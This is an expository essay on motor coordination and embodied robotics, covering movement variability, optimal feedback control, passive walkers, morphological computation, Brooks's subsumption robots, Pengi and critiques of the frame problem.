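Gray applied the same idea to batting. An 85-mile-an-hour pitch reaches the hitting zone in 479 milliseconds. A batter who shifts weight forward after 300 milliseconds has 179 left to bring the bat round, and one who shifts after 320 has 159. Gray counted variation as "good" if the two times added up to within 10 milliseconds of the ball's flight time, and as "bad" if they didn't. The table gives the results for fastballs, as standard deviations in milliseconds.

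| Training | Good variation before | Good variation after | Bad variation before | Bad variation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive virtual practice | 5.7 | 12.9 | 27.9 | 8.4 |
| Ordinary virtual practice | 9.9 | 10.2 | 20.2 | 14.3 |
| Real batting practice | 7.7 | 8.2 | 29.8 | 17.6 |
| No extra training | 8.2 | 9.0 | 23.3 | 11.2 |

Bad variation fell in every group, even the one without extra training, but good variation clearly increased only with adaptive training. Players whose good variation increased more also tended to improve more at hitting, with a correlation of 0.53 in the virtual test and 0.35 with real balls. These correlations don't show that the variation caused the improvement. Gray also notes that the virtual bat only vibrated when it met the ball, so players might coordinate a real swing differently.

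*Movements that are Both Variable and Optimal* (Latash, 2012) reports that practice typically reduces both good and bad variation at first, with bad variation falling faster. If people keep practising, bad variation stops falling but good variation continues to shrink, perhaps because they are settling on more efficient movements. In another experiment, people never repeated exactly the same task, and their good variation increased. Together with Gray's results, this suggests that varied practice teaches people to use more of their freedom, though repetition can have the opposite effect.

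### Is extra freedom a problem at all?

Latash thinks the phrase "problem of motor redundancy" is misleading, because it implies that the brain must get rid of the extra freedom and find a single solution. He and others prefer to call this freedom "abundance", and he describes it as a luxury. For example, a person carrying a mug of coffee can press down a door handle with the elbow of the same arm and still keep the mug level. An arm with only enough joints to hold the mug couldn't do both.

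The extra joints also helped in an experiment that Latash describes. People quickly drew a pistol and shot at a target while a rubber band was stretched across their elbow. Most hit the target on their first attempt with the band. The band changed how their joints moved, but mostly in ways that didn't affect their aim.

In some groups of neurological patients, movement is less stable mainly because it has too little good variation, not because it has too much bad variation. This suggests that varied movement is not only a sign of poor control. Stability can also make it harder for people to change what they are doing. The compensation between their fingers weakens 150 to 200 milliseconds before they change the force they are producing. Latash says that otherwise they would be working against their own synergies.

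Gomila and Müller described Bernstein's problem as finding the *optimal* way to move, which could require comparing a great many movements. Latash instead suggests that the brain looks for solutions that are good enough and keeps many of them available. A learner who can stop at a good-enough movement may never need to explore most of the alternatives. But this doesn't explain how a beginner finds a good-enough movement.

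### Correcting only what affects the task

Optimal feedback control explains why a good controller would allow harmless variation. Suppose the two fingers should produce a total of 10 newtons but are pressing with 6 and 5. Reducing the first finger's force by 1 newton would correct the total. Reducing each finger's force by half a newton would also correct it, and the sum of the squared changes would be 0.5 instead of 1. The pseudoinverse would give the same correction. If the fingers are pressing with 7 and 3, the total is already right and no correction is needed.

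Todorov and Jordan (2002), in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, showed that under uncertainty the best strategy for typical movement tasks is to correct deviations only when they interfere with the goal. Their supplementary notes to *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002) describe the model in three parts:

- The next state of the body is xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + Σᵢ Cᵢuₜεᵢ,ₜ.
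- The senses report yₜ = Hxₜ + ωₜ.
- The cost at each moment is xₜᵀQₜxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ.

Here x is the state of the body, such as its positions and speeds, and u is the set of motor commands. The matrices A and B give the effects of the current state and the commands. The numbers ε are random, and because the model multiplies them by the commands, stronger commands are noisier. H determines which parts of the state the senses measure, and ω is the noise in those measurements. The matrix Q sets the penalty for failing at the task, and R sets the penalty for effort.

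In the pressing example, Q would penalise only errors in the total force. Correcting a harmless difference between the fingers would take effort and add noise without reducing that error. The penalty on effort could also explain why people don't let harmless variation grow without limit. Latash notes that people never press with one finger alone, although that would give the right total. If the effort penalty is the sum of the squared forces, it is 100 for forces of 10 and 0, but only 50 for two forces of 5.

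The controller needs an estimate of the body's state, but sensory signals are noisy and arrive late. *Task‐dependent responses to muscle vibration during reaching* explains that the controller therefore combines those signals with predictions about how the body will move. The paper also says that experiments in which researchers physically disturbed people's movements directly support minimal intervention. It compares the principle to steering a boat, where waves require stronger corrections in a narrow channel than on the open sea.

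Other findings suggest that people don't always leave harmless variation alone. An example of such variation is that several fingers holding an object can all squeeze harder without moving it. *Spatio-temporal analysis reveals active control of both task-relevant and task-irrelevant variables* reports that people actively control variation that doesn't affect the task as well as variation that does. *Constraints on neural redundancy* tested a related prediction using an interface in which activity in the motor cortex moved a cursor. Minimal intervention didn't accurately predict the activity that had no effect on the cursor. This result counts against extending the principle to neurons, but not necessarily against using it to explain movement.

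Latash also objects more generally that most such methods assume the brain knows in advance how long a movement will take and can predict how it will unfold, and that researchers choose the cost function rather arbitrarily. The second objection is serious because researchers who can choose the cost function freely could make almost any movement look optimal. One response is to calculate the cost function from people's behaviour on some tasks and test whether it predicts their behaviour on others.

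With the linear equations above, the computation needed to find the best corrections grows roughly as the cube of the number of quantities in the state. Park's count of 100 degrees of freedom gives 200 quantities, a position and a speed for each, so the calculation would take some millions of operations per time step, which is easy for a computer. But a real body doesn't follow linear equations, and a table with ten values for each of the 200 quantities would have 10²⁰⁰ entries, which is Bellman's curse of dimensionality again. Optimal feedback control therefore explains what makes a good rule for movement better than it explains how a person finds one.

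### Predictions instead of commands

Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, replaces motor commands with predictions. To reach for a cup, the brain predicts what the arm would feel like if it were already moving towards the cup. The actual sensations differ from the predicted ones, so spinal reflexes contract muscles until the two match. For this to work, the brain must temporarily give less weight to the evidence that the arm is still at rest.

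Latash favours a theory that also relies on reflexes, though it isn't a version of active inference. Muscles resist being stretched beyond a certain length, and in this theory the brain moves the arm by changing the length at which the resistance begins. The brain doesn't need to specify the resulting force, which depends on where the arm is and what is pushing against it. For a pointing movement, the brain might set only three coordinates for the hand, and lower levels of the nervous system would convert these into settings for joints and muscles.

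The dispute with optimal control is partly about where the goal of a movement is represented. In optimal control, a cost function defines the goal, and the controller works out commands that keep the function's value low. Friston argues that a separate cost function is unnecessary because the brain's expectations about its own movements can specify the goal instead. Defenders of optimal control can reply that something still has to determine which movements the brain should expect. Researchers can often translate a cost function into expectations and back, so it is hard to decide between the theories by watching how people move. Evidence about which signals the brain sends to the spinal cord would be more useful.

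Active inference reduces the need to calculate muscle forces, but it doesn't solve the problem of extra joints. Each arm posture determines the lengths of the arm's muscles, so the brain could predict those lengths once it had chosen a posture. But many postures put the hand on the same cup, and the brain or the reflexes must still settle on one.

### How much depends on sensory feedback?

A person can reduce the number of commands without any sensory feedback by activating muscles in fixed groups or holding joints such as the wrist rigid. Optimal feedback control and active inference depend on a perception-action loop, because the controller or the reflexes must respond to what the body senses, but neither theory requires the person to explore.

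It is harder to tell whether the pattern of harmless variation depends on feedback. Martin and colleagues investigated this with a computer model of an arm with four joints, which they compared with pointing movements by three volunteers. They added random noise to different parts of the model and found three causes of the pattern, all of which they think contribute:

- The model's commands keep tighter control over joint combinations that move the hand than over those that don't, so noise in the commands builds up mostly where it is harmless.
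- The muscles produce noisy forces, which the arm's control only partly suppresses.
- The model senses the arm's actual posture and accepts changes that don't affect the hand, instead of pulling the joints back to where they were.

Only the last of these uses the sensed posture to change the motor commands. *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning* describes a model that produces the pattern without sensory feedback. In a task of pointing to a line, the model tenses opposing muscles in advance, which makes the arm resist disturbances that would push it off the line more than those that would push it along the line. A person whose movements vary more in harmless ways than in harmful ones therefore isn't necessarily sensing and correcting errors.

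People's responses to disturbances are better evidence. If something pushes a person's arm during a reach, the hand can still arrive at the target with the joints in a new combination. Martin and colleagues' model reproduced this only when it used the sensed posture to update its commands.

Very fast movements leave less time for such corrections. Bernstein studied two leading concert pianists, Konstantin Igumnov and Egon Petri, as they played octaves at different speeds. As Biryukova and Sirotkina describe, the forces at the elbow and wrist varied independently when the pianists played slowly. Above 400 strikes a minute, which leaves 150 milliseconds for each, the hand moved much like a weight on a spring, driven by the muscles of the forearm and upper arm. Bernstein concluded that pianists shouldn't begin learning a fast passage by playing it slowly, because the two speeds require different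 kinds of coordination.

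## How much control can the mechanics of a body take over?

A robot running at several strides a second has little time to correct its movements. Springy legs and well-placed weight can reduce the number of corrections it needs, because the springs and the ground push a badly placed leg back towards its usual rhythm. Engineers have used this effect to build robots that hop and run with very simple controllers, and a machine that walks with no control of its gait.

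### Walking downhill

*Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) described a machine with two stiff legs, curved feet and a hinge at the hip. After being started by hand at the top of a ramp, it settled into a steady walk within a few steps. On a slope of 2.5%, it moved at 0.46 metres per second. While one leg supported the machine, the other swung forward like a pendulum and landed in time to catch it. The timing came from the shape and weight of the legs.

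McGeer explained the steadiness with a wagon wheel that has lost its rim and rolls downhill on its spokes. Each time a spoke hits the ground, the wheel loses a fixed share of its energy, and each step down the slope adds a fixed amount. If a share c remains after each collision and the slope adds an amount g, the energy after the next collision is:

Eₖ₊₁ = c(Eₖ + g)

Suppose that at each step the slope adds 1 joule and the collision then removes 20% of the energy. A wheel that starts with 4 joules rises to 5, loses 1, and returns to 4. A wheel that starts with 6 joules has 5.6 after one step and 5.28 after two, while one that starts with 2 has 2.4 and then 2.72. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining difference from 4 joules, without anything measuring the wheel's speed.

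McGeer calculated how small disturbances would fade in his two-legged machine. An error in speed shrinks to 70% of its size with each step. A mismatch between step length and speed shrinks to 83% but changes direction each time, so a step that is too long is followed by one that is too short.

The machine worked only within limits. Given the rolling friction that McGeer inferred from his measurements, its gait should become unstable on slopes below 0.8%. A little friction in the hip could destroy the gait, so he used ball bearings. Shifting the weight of the legs by a few millimetres noticeably changed how the machine felt to the person starting it. A typical passive walker could survive a push up to about a quarter as strong as the push needed to topple it when it stood with its legs locked.

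The machine also needed tiny motors to lift its feet, because its stiff legs would otherwise catch on the ground as they swung forward. The motors wasted about 3 joules per step, while the walking itself used about 0.2. McGeer calculated that passive knees could lift the feet instead.

Passive walkers get their energy from walking down a slope, so they can't cross level ground. *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) describes three robots that use small power sources instead of gravity. They walked on level ground with less energy and less control than other powered robots. *Actuating a Simple 3D Passive Dynamic Walker* reports that good mechanical design made it relatively easy to create controllers for walking on flat ground and up a small slope.

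### Puppy

*Self-Stabilization and Behavioral Diversity of Embodied Adaptive Locomotion* (Iida and Pfeifer, 2004) describes tests at the University of Zurich of a small four-legged robot called Puppy. Each leg had two motors and a passive elastic joint, which had a spring but no motor. To make Puppy run, Iida and Pfeifer drove only the four hip and shoulder motors, swinging each back and forth in a sine wave. The only feedback was inside the motors, which compared their own angle with the commanded one. The controller had no information about whether a foot was on the ground or how far the body was tilting.

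Puppy still ran steadily, at times with all four feet in the air. Changing either the frequency of the sine waves or their phase (the delay between the front and hind legs) varied its speed from about 20 to 50 centimetres per second.

To find out why the gait was stable, Iida and Pfeifer measured the angle of an imaginary line from the hip to the point where the foot touched the ground, once when the foot landed and again when it lifted off. A smaller angle at landing tended to produce a larger one at lift-off, and a small lift-off angle tended to precede a large one on the next step. For example, a leg that left the ground 4 degrees too far one way might be 2 degrees off the other way on the next step, then 1 degree off the first way. McGeer's walker showed the same alternating pattern. The gait is stable only if each error is smaller than the last, since equal errors would alternate forever.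 The measurements came from ten runs of only six leg steps each, so they are better evidence of the pattern than of how large a disturbance Puppy could survive.

The 2005 paper by Iida, Gómez and Pfeifer, which Gomila and Müller cite, used a simpler version of the robot with one motor per leg. *Morphological computation for adaptive behavior and cognition* (Pfeifer, Iida and Gómez, 2006) summarises the experiment. The robot had more than one stable gait, including a slow one with high hops and a faster one with lower hops. Its feet had little grip and could slide, which helped it recover from small disturbances. It again had no sensory feedback outside the motors.

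According to *Self-organized adaptive legged locomotion in a compliant quadruped robot* (Buchli and Ijspeert, 2008), the researchers found the robot's settings by hand, and the robot didn't learn anything from running.

The simple controller avoids a combinatorial explosion. Setting the angles of four motors at 20 moments in a stride takes 80 numbers, and ten settings for each number allow 10⁸⁰ movements. Puppy's sine waves need only six numbers: a frequency, a phase, and a size and centre position for the swing of each pair of legs. Ten settings for each allow a million combinations. The designer reduced the number of possibilities by choosing sine waves, which a stiff-legged robot could also follow. The springs made such crude commands good enough for running.

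### Stumpy

Another Zurich robot, Stumpy, had only two motorised joints. Iida, Dravid and Paul, in *Design and Control of a Pendulum Driven Hopping Robot*, built it from aluminium and oak, with springy feet and no legs. A waist joint swung the upper body from side to side, which lifted the feet in turn. A shoulder joint twisted a weighted beam, which carried the lifted foot forwards or backwards. Small changes to these two motions produced a variety of movements:

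| Change in control | Result |
|---|---|
| Swing the waist faster | Walking becomes running |
| Reverse the timing of the shoulder relative to the waist | The robot moves backwards |
| Drive the shoulder harder in one direction | The robot turns |
| Drive it much harder in one direction | The robot turns almost on the spot |
| Swing the waist around a point to one side | The robot hops or shuffles sideways |

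When Iida and Pfeifer disturbed Stumpy's gait, its feet regained their rhythm after about five seconds. But the waist motor had to run within a narrow range of voltages that suited the body's natural frequency. Small differences in friction and slight bumps in the ground also affected the robot's course, and Iida and colleagues concluded that it would need sensory feedback to deal with them.

Robots without such feedback can still be fast. *Towards Dynamic Trot Gait Locomotion* (2013) describes Cheetah-cub, a springy four-legged robot that reached 6.9 body lengths per second. It stabilised itself without sensory feedback in tests on flat ground and with a step down.

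### Cheap design and morphological computation

Cheap design means building a robot to exploit the physics of its body and surroundings, so that its controller can be simpler. Morphological computation is the related idea that a body's shape and materials can do work that people usually attribute to a controller.

Pfeifer and colleagues give the example of the Yokoi hand, which has 13 degrees of freedom, elastic tendons and soft fingertips. With ten settings for each degree of freedom, it has 10¹³ possible postures. To pick something up, the controller only sends a command to close, and the fingers bend until they fit around the object. Neither the controller nor the designer has to specify the final posture or the object's shape. This is the clearest case here of mechanics replacing a choice among many postures. However, a loose fit isn't enough for tasks such as threading a needle.

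The robotic fish Wanda has a single motor that wags an elastic tail. Moving the centre of the wag to one side makes the fish turn. It sinks when it swims slowly, but when it turns at speed its body tilts and the water pushes it upwards. One motor can therefore steer the fish in three dimensions, although it can't control speed, direction and depth independently.

The computation such bodies save is hard to measure, partly because a spring exerts a force without computing it the way a program does. Pfeifer and colleagues admit that morphological computation had "defied serious quantification efforts" and suggest comparing a controlled leg swing with a passive one. That comparison would measure the saving for only one controller, and a better controller might need much less computation.

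In *The Role of Feedback in Morphological Computation with Compliant Bodies*, Hauser, Ijspeert and colleagues supported the idea with a mathematical theory. They simulated complex networks of masses and springs and trained them to produce many different rhythmic movements. Training adjusted only the weights of a simple linear feedback device, while the springs supplied the more complicated behaviour. According to the theory, a springy body needs feedback to generate such adaptive rhythms, which suggests that mechanics can simplify the controller but can't always replace it.

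### Using the body as a sensor

A body that responds strongly to its surroundings can also provide information about them. Iida and Pfeifer, in *Structuring Sensory Information through Body Dynamics*, tested this with a computer model of Puppy. They added a switch that detected when a front foot touched the ground, and a sensor for forward speed. For each ten-second run, they recorded the average speed and how much the foot's time in the air varied, where little variation meant a regular gait.

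They repeated these runs at many frequencies and phases, with three body weights and three levels of ground friction. The results suggested which movements would help the robot detect differences in weight or friction. It could tell a body of 0.5 kilograms from one of 1 kilogram by running at 3.5 cycles per second, with its front and hind legs about a sixth of a cycle apart, and checking its speed. It could tell low friction from high by using the foot switch at 3.5 cycles per second or the speed sensor at 1.5. No setting clearly distinguished a body of 1 kilogram from one of 1.5.

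A robot that runs in a certain way to find out how slippery the floor is would be actively exploring, unlike the original Puppy. It would first need a record of how it moves under each condition. Testing every combination of 20 frequencies and 20 phases for ten seconds takes over an hour. Repeating those tests for all nine combinations of three weights and three levels of friction would take ten hours, and a third property with three values would raise that to 30. Iida and Pfeifer varied weight and friction separately, so their experiment doesn't show whether a robot could identify both at once. The springs simplify the sensing, but the number of trials can still grow exponentially with the number of unknown properties.

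### Does the search move to the designer?

A designer still has to find a body that works. Iida writes in *Biologically Inspired Motor Control for Underactuated Robots* that this is difficult when a robot has joints without motors. The designer must consider the distribution of mass, the friction in the joints and many other properties, and most of the resulting robots have only one or two patterns of behaviour. He describes a two-legged robot with one motor at each hip and springs across its knees and ankles. It could walk and run, but switching between the two required changing the spring constants as well as the motor settings.

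The search for a working design can be small. McGeer described his walker with five main properties, such as the size of the feet and the height of the legs' centre of mass. Testing ten values of each would mean checking 100,000 designs. When a suitable gait exists, solving his equations for it takes about five rounds of calculation, so a modern computer could check every design in minutes. He also found that walking was possible across a broad range of values for most of these properties. Even a long search may be worthwhile, because the designer does it once and the robot benefits at every step.

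Puppy is harder to design. Its feet slide and leave the ground, so an engineer has to simulate or build each version. The best controller also depends on the body. Iida, Pfeifer and Seyfarth, in *AI in Locomotion*, found that the same motor movement could drive a robotic fish quickly or slowly depending on the material of its tail fin. An engineer who perfects the body before the controller may miss the best combination. But designing them together multiplies the possibilities. Combining 100,000 bodies with a million settings for the sine waves gives 10¹¹ combinations, and testing each for ten seconds would take more than 30,000 years.

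Automatic design methods try only a small fraction of the combinations. In one experiment that Pfeifer and colleagues describe, artificial evolution rearranged the light sensors on a real robot that had to keep a fixed distance from an obstacle. When the robot moves at a constant speed, objects to the side cross its field of view faster than objects ahead. In all three runs, the sensors ended up closer together towards the front, which compensates for this difference and let the robot use identical motion detectors everywhere. Evolving the body to suit a fixed set of detectors is a much smaller task than designing both from scratch.

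Sensory feedback can also take over some of the tuning. Buchli, Righetti and Ijspeert (2006), in *Adaptive Frequency Oscillators Applied to Dynamic Walking II*, noted that nobody knew how to build controllers for such bodies systematically. Buchli and Ijspeert later gave a version of Puppy a controller that adjusted its own frequency. A sensor measured how the body bounced. The controller's frequency rose if the bounces kept pushing its rhythm ahead and fell if they held it back. These adjustments balanced out once the rhythm matched the body's natural frequency.

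When the researchers reduced the robot's weight from 0.905 to 0.695 kilograms, the controller immediately began to adapt. This perception-action loop reduces the search because the sensor signal shows which way to change the frequency, so the robot doesn't need to try every value. But people still set the robot's posture and the size of its leg movements.

A larger change in the surroundings may require a different sequence of movements. In *Cheap Design Approach to Adaptive Behavior*, Iida acknowledges the common criticism that a body that depends on its environment will fail when the environment changes. Soft legs can make recovery harder, because a motor that acts through a soft spring is slow to change the force on the ground. Iida replies in part that a well-designed body leaves less for the robot to learn.

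He and Russ Tedrake tested this with a one-legged hopping robot that had to cross a series of large steps. A learning program chose only the motor's frequency for each hop. With ten frequencies, 12 hops would allow 10¹² sequences, but the program found one that worked after a few hundred attempts in simulation. It received a reward for distance and a penalty for falling, so it could build on sequences that had carried the robot part of the way. At one point it found no frequency that would get the robot past the twelfth hop until it changed the frequency for the ninth. The real robot then used the same sequence to hop over the steps. But the program had to start learning again on new terrain, because it had learned a list of frequencies for one set of steps, not how to respond to the terrain ahead.

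## Can sensing the world replace a stored model of it?

A robot that senses the ground ahead can adjust its movements when the terrain changes, instead of learning a new sequence for each set of steps. Frequent sensing could also replace some of the reasoning that a stored description requires. A logical program must prove that block A is still blue after being moved to the garden, but a robot with a camera can look at A. The robot needs no frame axiom about colour and movement, because it stores no colour that could be out of date.

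Looking can reveal indirect effects too. A robot that looks into the cup it has taken from a cupboard sees the spoon inside, without needing a rule about the contents of containers. But it has to look in the right place at the right time, and it can't see into a closed box.

Rodney Brooks built a series of mobile robots at MIT around this idea. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argued that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail. He added that the trick "is to sense it appropriately and often enough."

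### The subsumption architecture

A classical robot uses its sensors to build a description of the world, plans with that description, and then moves. Brooks's subsumption architecture instead consists of layers of simple circuits, each of which connects sensing to action and produces its own behaviour. The designer gets the lowest layer working and then adds another, which can override some of the signals in the layer below.

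Brooks's first robot, Allen, had sonar sensors, which measure distance with sound, and three layers:

1. The first layer avoided obstacles. It treated each sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, which weakened with the square of the distance, and moved Allen in the direction of the total force. A separate reflex stopped the robot if something was right in front of it as it moved forward.
2. The second layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds it chose a random direction, combined this with the push from nearby obstacles, and used the result in place of the first layer's direction. The stopping reflex still worked.
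3. The third layer looked for distant places and headed towards them. Its direction replaced the random one, but obstacles could still push Allen off course, so this layer measured how the robot had actually moved and corrected the direction.

For example, an object one metre to Allen's right might push it left with a force of 1, while an object two metres to its left would push it right with a force of ¼. Allen would then move left.

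When a higher layer overrides a lower one, its signal blocks the lower layer's signal for two ticks of the robot's clock, or about 0.08 seconds on most of Brooks's robots. The higher layer has to keep sending signals to stay in control. If it stops, the lower layer takes over again almost at once.

This design can avoid a combinatorial explosion. Suppose a robot has twelve sonar sensors that each distinguish ten distances. A table with an action for every combination of readings would need 10¹² rows, but adding up twelve forces takes only a few dozen steps of arithmetic. This works because the robot can calculate the push from each obstacle separately. However, the robot can get stuck if the push from a wall between it and its destination cancels the force driving it forward. A motion planner could find a way around the wall, but it would need a map.

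Another of the robots, Herbert, wandered around offices and collected empty drink cans from people's desks. Its behaviours exchanged no messages. One used a laser to find a can and drove the robot until its arm was in front of the can. The arm's behaviours monitored the wheels and began to search when the wheels stopped. A reflex closed the hand whenever something broke a beam of infrared light between the fingers. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and the arm would retract just as if it had found the can itself. Herbert had no plan that could go out of date, but the reflex detected only that something was between the fingers, so a pen would also have triggered it.

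Brooks used the same approach for walking in Genghis, a one-kilogram robot with six legs and twelve motors. Ten settings for each motor would allow 10¹² combinations, but no part of Genghis compared them. Different parts of the network controlled the motors separately, and the robot walked over rough ground without storing the position of its body or even of a whole leg. Its first layers made it stand up and walk without sensing anything. Later layers used force sensors to adapt to the ground and whiskers to lift its feet over obstacles. Brooks reports that he could add each ability without changing the circuits that already worked.

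He was less sure how far this could go. He listed getting more than a dozen behaviours to cooperate as an unsolved problem, and admitted that simple behaviours weren't guaranteed to produce a useful result when they interacted. Twelve behaviours that can each be on or off have 4,096 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion, so a designer can't test them all.

### Pengi

Philip Agre and David Chapman, also at MIT, wrote a program that played a video game in which the player controls a penguin among bees and ice cubes. A bee can kill the penguin by stinging it or by kicking an ice cube into it. The penguin can kill a bee only with a kicked ice cube. In *Pengi* (1987), they described the program's behaviour as apparently planned, although it had no explicit model of the world.

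A classical program would give each object its own name, such as BEE-34, and keep a record of where it was. Pengi used deictic representation, which identifies things by their relation to the agent and their role in what it is doing. Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, gives "the-bee-I-am-attacking" as an example. If Pengi switches to attacking another bee, that bee takes over the role, and everything Pengi can do about a bee it is attacking now applies to the new bee.

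Sensing the world instead of storing a model of it can greatly reduce the number of cases to consider. Pengi's best trick involves an ice cube that it kicks, a second cube that stops the first, and a bee. On a board with 60 cubes and five bees, there are 60 × 59 × 5 = 17,700 ways to fill these three roles. A program that matches a general rule against a list of named objects may have to try many of them. Pengi has a single set of circuits for the three roles, though its visual system still has to find objects to fill them.

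When no ice cube is lined up with a bee, Pengi looks for a cube that it can kick into a second one, so that the first cube stops in line with the bee. To predict where a cube will stop, Pengi traces a line across the screen from the cube and marks the first thing in the way. This is one of about twenty visual operations, which also include finding an object of a given colour and checking whether things are lined up. If the path is clear, Pengi kicks the cube, moves the penguin behind it, and kicks it again at the bee.

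Pengi doesn't store these steps as a plan. It makes the second kick because it sees a cube lined up with a bee, and it would do the same if another bee had kicked the cube there. If the target flies away, Pengi responds to the new situation. Agre asks why you would maintain a model when you can look and see.

According to Agre, Pengi played slightly better than he did and occasionally won. The program still relied on some stored information. The circuits that chose its actions had no memory, but its visual system kept markers on important objects, and the results of each visual operation remained available for one more clock tick. Pengi also never had to interpret an image, because its simulated visual system took the answers directly from the game's internal data. It could always see the whole board. Agre acknowledged these limits and said that other activities would require more memory.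 Chapman's *Penguins Can Make Cake* later defended Pengi against Matthew Ginsberg's criticism of universal plans, which specify in advance what to do in every situation.

Naming things by their roles can also cause mistakes. Agre once put his coffee mug on a newspaper he was reading outdoors to stop the wind from lifting it. When he later picked up the mug to take a sip, the newspaper started to blow away. He had treated the mug as the cup he was drinking from and forgotten that it was also his paperweight. Dennett's robot R1 made a similar mistake when it treated the wagon as a way to move its battery and ignored the bomb. Agre could see both the mug and the newspaper, so seeing the relevant objects does not always prevent such mistakes.

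### Moving to get a better view

A robot can sometimes answer a hard question about an image by getting a different image, an approach called active perception. *Revisiting Active Perception* (Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos, 2016) defines an active perceiver as an agent that "knows why it wishes to sense" and then chooses what, how, when and where to sense.

They imagine a robot that needs a knife to make a Greek salad in a cluttered kitchen. When its program identifies an object in an image as a knife, it is right nine times out of ten. That may be good enough for searching a photo collection, but the robot would reach for the wrong object one time in ten. The robot could look again from another angle, where the program recognises 90% of knives and mistakes 10% of other objects for knives. If its errors from the two angles are independent, an object that passes both tests is a knife 81 times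 out of 82. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because something that looks like a knife from one angle may also look like one from another.

If a knife is hidden behind a bowl, a robot can't find it by analysing the first image. The robot has to look round the bowl or push it aside. Bajcsy and colleagues trace this idea back to Harry Barrow and Robin Popplestone, who suggested in 1971 that a machine could walk round an object or prod it to find out more.

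Moving a camera can also simplify the control of a hand. In 1991 the computer scientist Dana Ballard pointed out that a moving robot could keep its camera pointed at a target and control its actions relative to that target. To reach for a cup, for example, it could keep reducing the gap between its hand and the cup in the camera image, without calculating where either is in the room.

Wheeler describes a robot that Nicolas Franceschini and colleagues built in 1992 to reach a light without hitting anything. Its main eye, based partly on a fly's, detects only motion, so it is blind when the robot stands still. When the robot moves, the edges of obstacles sweep across the eye, and the robot makes a temporary map of their directions. It then chooses the obstacle-free heading closest to the light. The next movement produces a new map. The robot never calculates an obstacle's shape or position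 in the room.

Active perception still requires stored knowledge. The salad robot looks behind the bowl because it expects to find a knife in the kitchen and has some idea of where one could be hidden. Under Bajcsy and colleagues' definition, the agent's expectations must guide what it senses, which excludes a fixed loop between sensing and action, such as Allen's first layer. Active perception is also compatible with symbolic planning. Shakey, the robot that used STRIPS, could plan how to use its cameras and other sensors as well as how to move.

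### What looking can't supply

Brooks's approach suits tasks in which a robot can see what to do next. *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (Kirsh, 1991) gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle. A person can find out whether a piece fits by trying it, and a piece that fits never prevents a later one from fitting. The person therefore doesn't need to remember the shapes of all the pieces or think several moves ahead.

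Kirsh attributes to Brooks the view that about 97% of human activity is like this, in the sense that it doesn't require concepts. For Kirsh, having a concept includes being able to recognise what different things have in common and to combine that idea with others. Someone with the concept of red can recognise a red apple and also think about red paint that isn't there. He lists five kinds of activity that the senses alone can't guide:

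- dealing with other people or animals, which often means predicting what they will do
- preparing for events that are too far away or too far in the future to sense
- following a recipe or taking advice from someone who sees the situation differently
- solving problems such as how much paper is needed to wrap a parcel
- creative activities such as conversation and music.

Making tea for guests combines several of these. Pouring and stirring can depend on what the person sees at that moment. But the person also has to remember how many guests there are, put out enough cups, and arrange them on the tray so they won't fall over on the way to the sitting room. Unlike a jigsaw piece, a teapot in the wrong place can leave no room for the cups.

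Many of Kirsh's examples show a need for memory or prediction more clearly than a need for concepts. A robot can have some memory without storing sentences about the world. Brooks's robot Toto built a map of walls, corridors and other landmarks by assigning a small group of circuits to each new landmark. Links between these groups showed which places were next to each other. When somebody sent Toto to a place, a signal spread from the destination through the links and guided the robot there. So Brooks's claim that "the world is its own best model" still allowed a robot to store some information.

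Kirsh's argument is stronger when a robot has to combine information in new ways. With 50 concepts for objects and 20 for relations such as "on" or "behind", a robot can represent 49,000 possible facts about pairs of different objects. A designer who avoided concepts might need a separate circuit for each fact that mattered. Kirsh similarly argues that if a fault can have many causes, a repair robot made only of simple circuits needs a vast number of internal states to respond correctly to each one. Concepts shorten the description in such cases, so removing them can make the combinatorial explosion worse.

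Stored descriptions also help a robot learn. A circuit that finds drink cans by looking for a red streak won't find a coffee cup, even if the robot could pick up both in almost the same way. A more abstract description could help the robot recognize what the two have in common. Even retracing a route can require more than stored images, because a landmark may look completely different from behind.

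Brooks answered some of these objections by pointing out that elephants don't play chess, yet nobody concludes that their intelligence isn't worth studying. Researchers in symbolic AI worked on one narrow problem at a time, and he wanted the same freedom to begin with simple abilities. This is a fair defence of his research programme, but it doesn't show that adding more layers will eventually produce a robot that can take advice.

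A robot that stores facts also has to decide again what has changed. If it remembers leaving a cup in the kitchen, it has to assume the cup is still there, just as STRIPS leaves facts on its list. But the robot can check when it arrives, so an error may result only in a wasted trip. It has to maintain only the facts it needs and can't currently see, which may be far fewer than all the facts it could store.

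Checking afterwards doesn't help when a mistake is irreversible. Kirsh points out that Brooks's approach assumes a world in which a bad move seldom leaves the robot unable to recover. R1 could have seen the bomb on the wagon, but not the explosion in time to prevent it. To avoid the explosion, the robot needed either a reflex to stay away from bombs or a way to predict what would happen.

### Did the robots solve the frame problem?

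Brooks later wrote that one of his simulated robots could handle the frame problem because it never used an internal description that might go out of date. Dreyfus replied that Brooks's robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem". They responded to a few fixed features that their sensors could detect, so they never had to determine what was relevant in a new situation. He made the same criticism of Pengi, because Agre and Chapman had decided beforehand what could matter in the game and the program learned nothing from playing.

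The criticism is too harsh if it refers to the original frame problem in logic. Herbert didn't need axioms stating that a desk stayed where it was when the arm moved, because it could sense the desk again. But Dreyfus is right about relevance. Herbert would have taken a can from a desk even if somebody had wired the can to a bomb. Agre seemed to accept a similar limit when he wrote that Pengi's skill at the game proved nothing about making breakfast. He said the program couldn't have formed the new representations it needed if the bees had changed their behaviour substantially.

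Dreyfus also pointed to Cog, a humanoid robot that Brooks and Dennett planned in the 1990s. They hoped it would speak and control its hands and eyes, among other abilities. By 2007 it was in a museum, and Dreyfus said the project had achieved none of its goals. Dennett told him it had been making progress but had too few graduate students. Dreyfus thought the failure showed a deeper mistake, the belief that adding a little complexity to insect-like intelligence could produce human-like intelligence. One unfinished project is weak evidence for his view, since robots can fail for many reasons.

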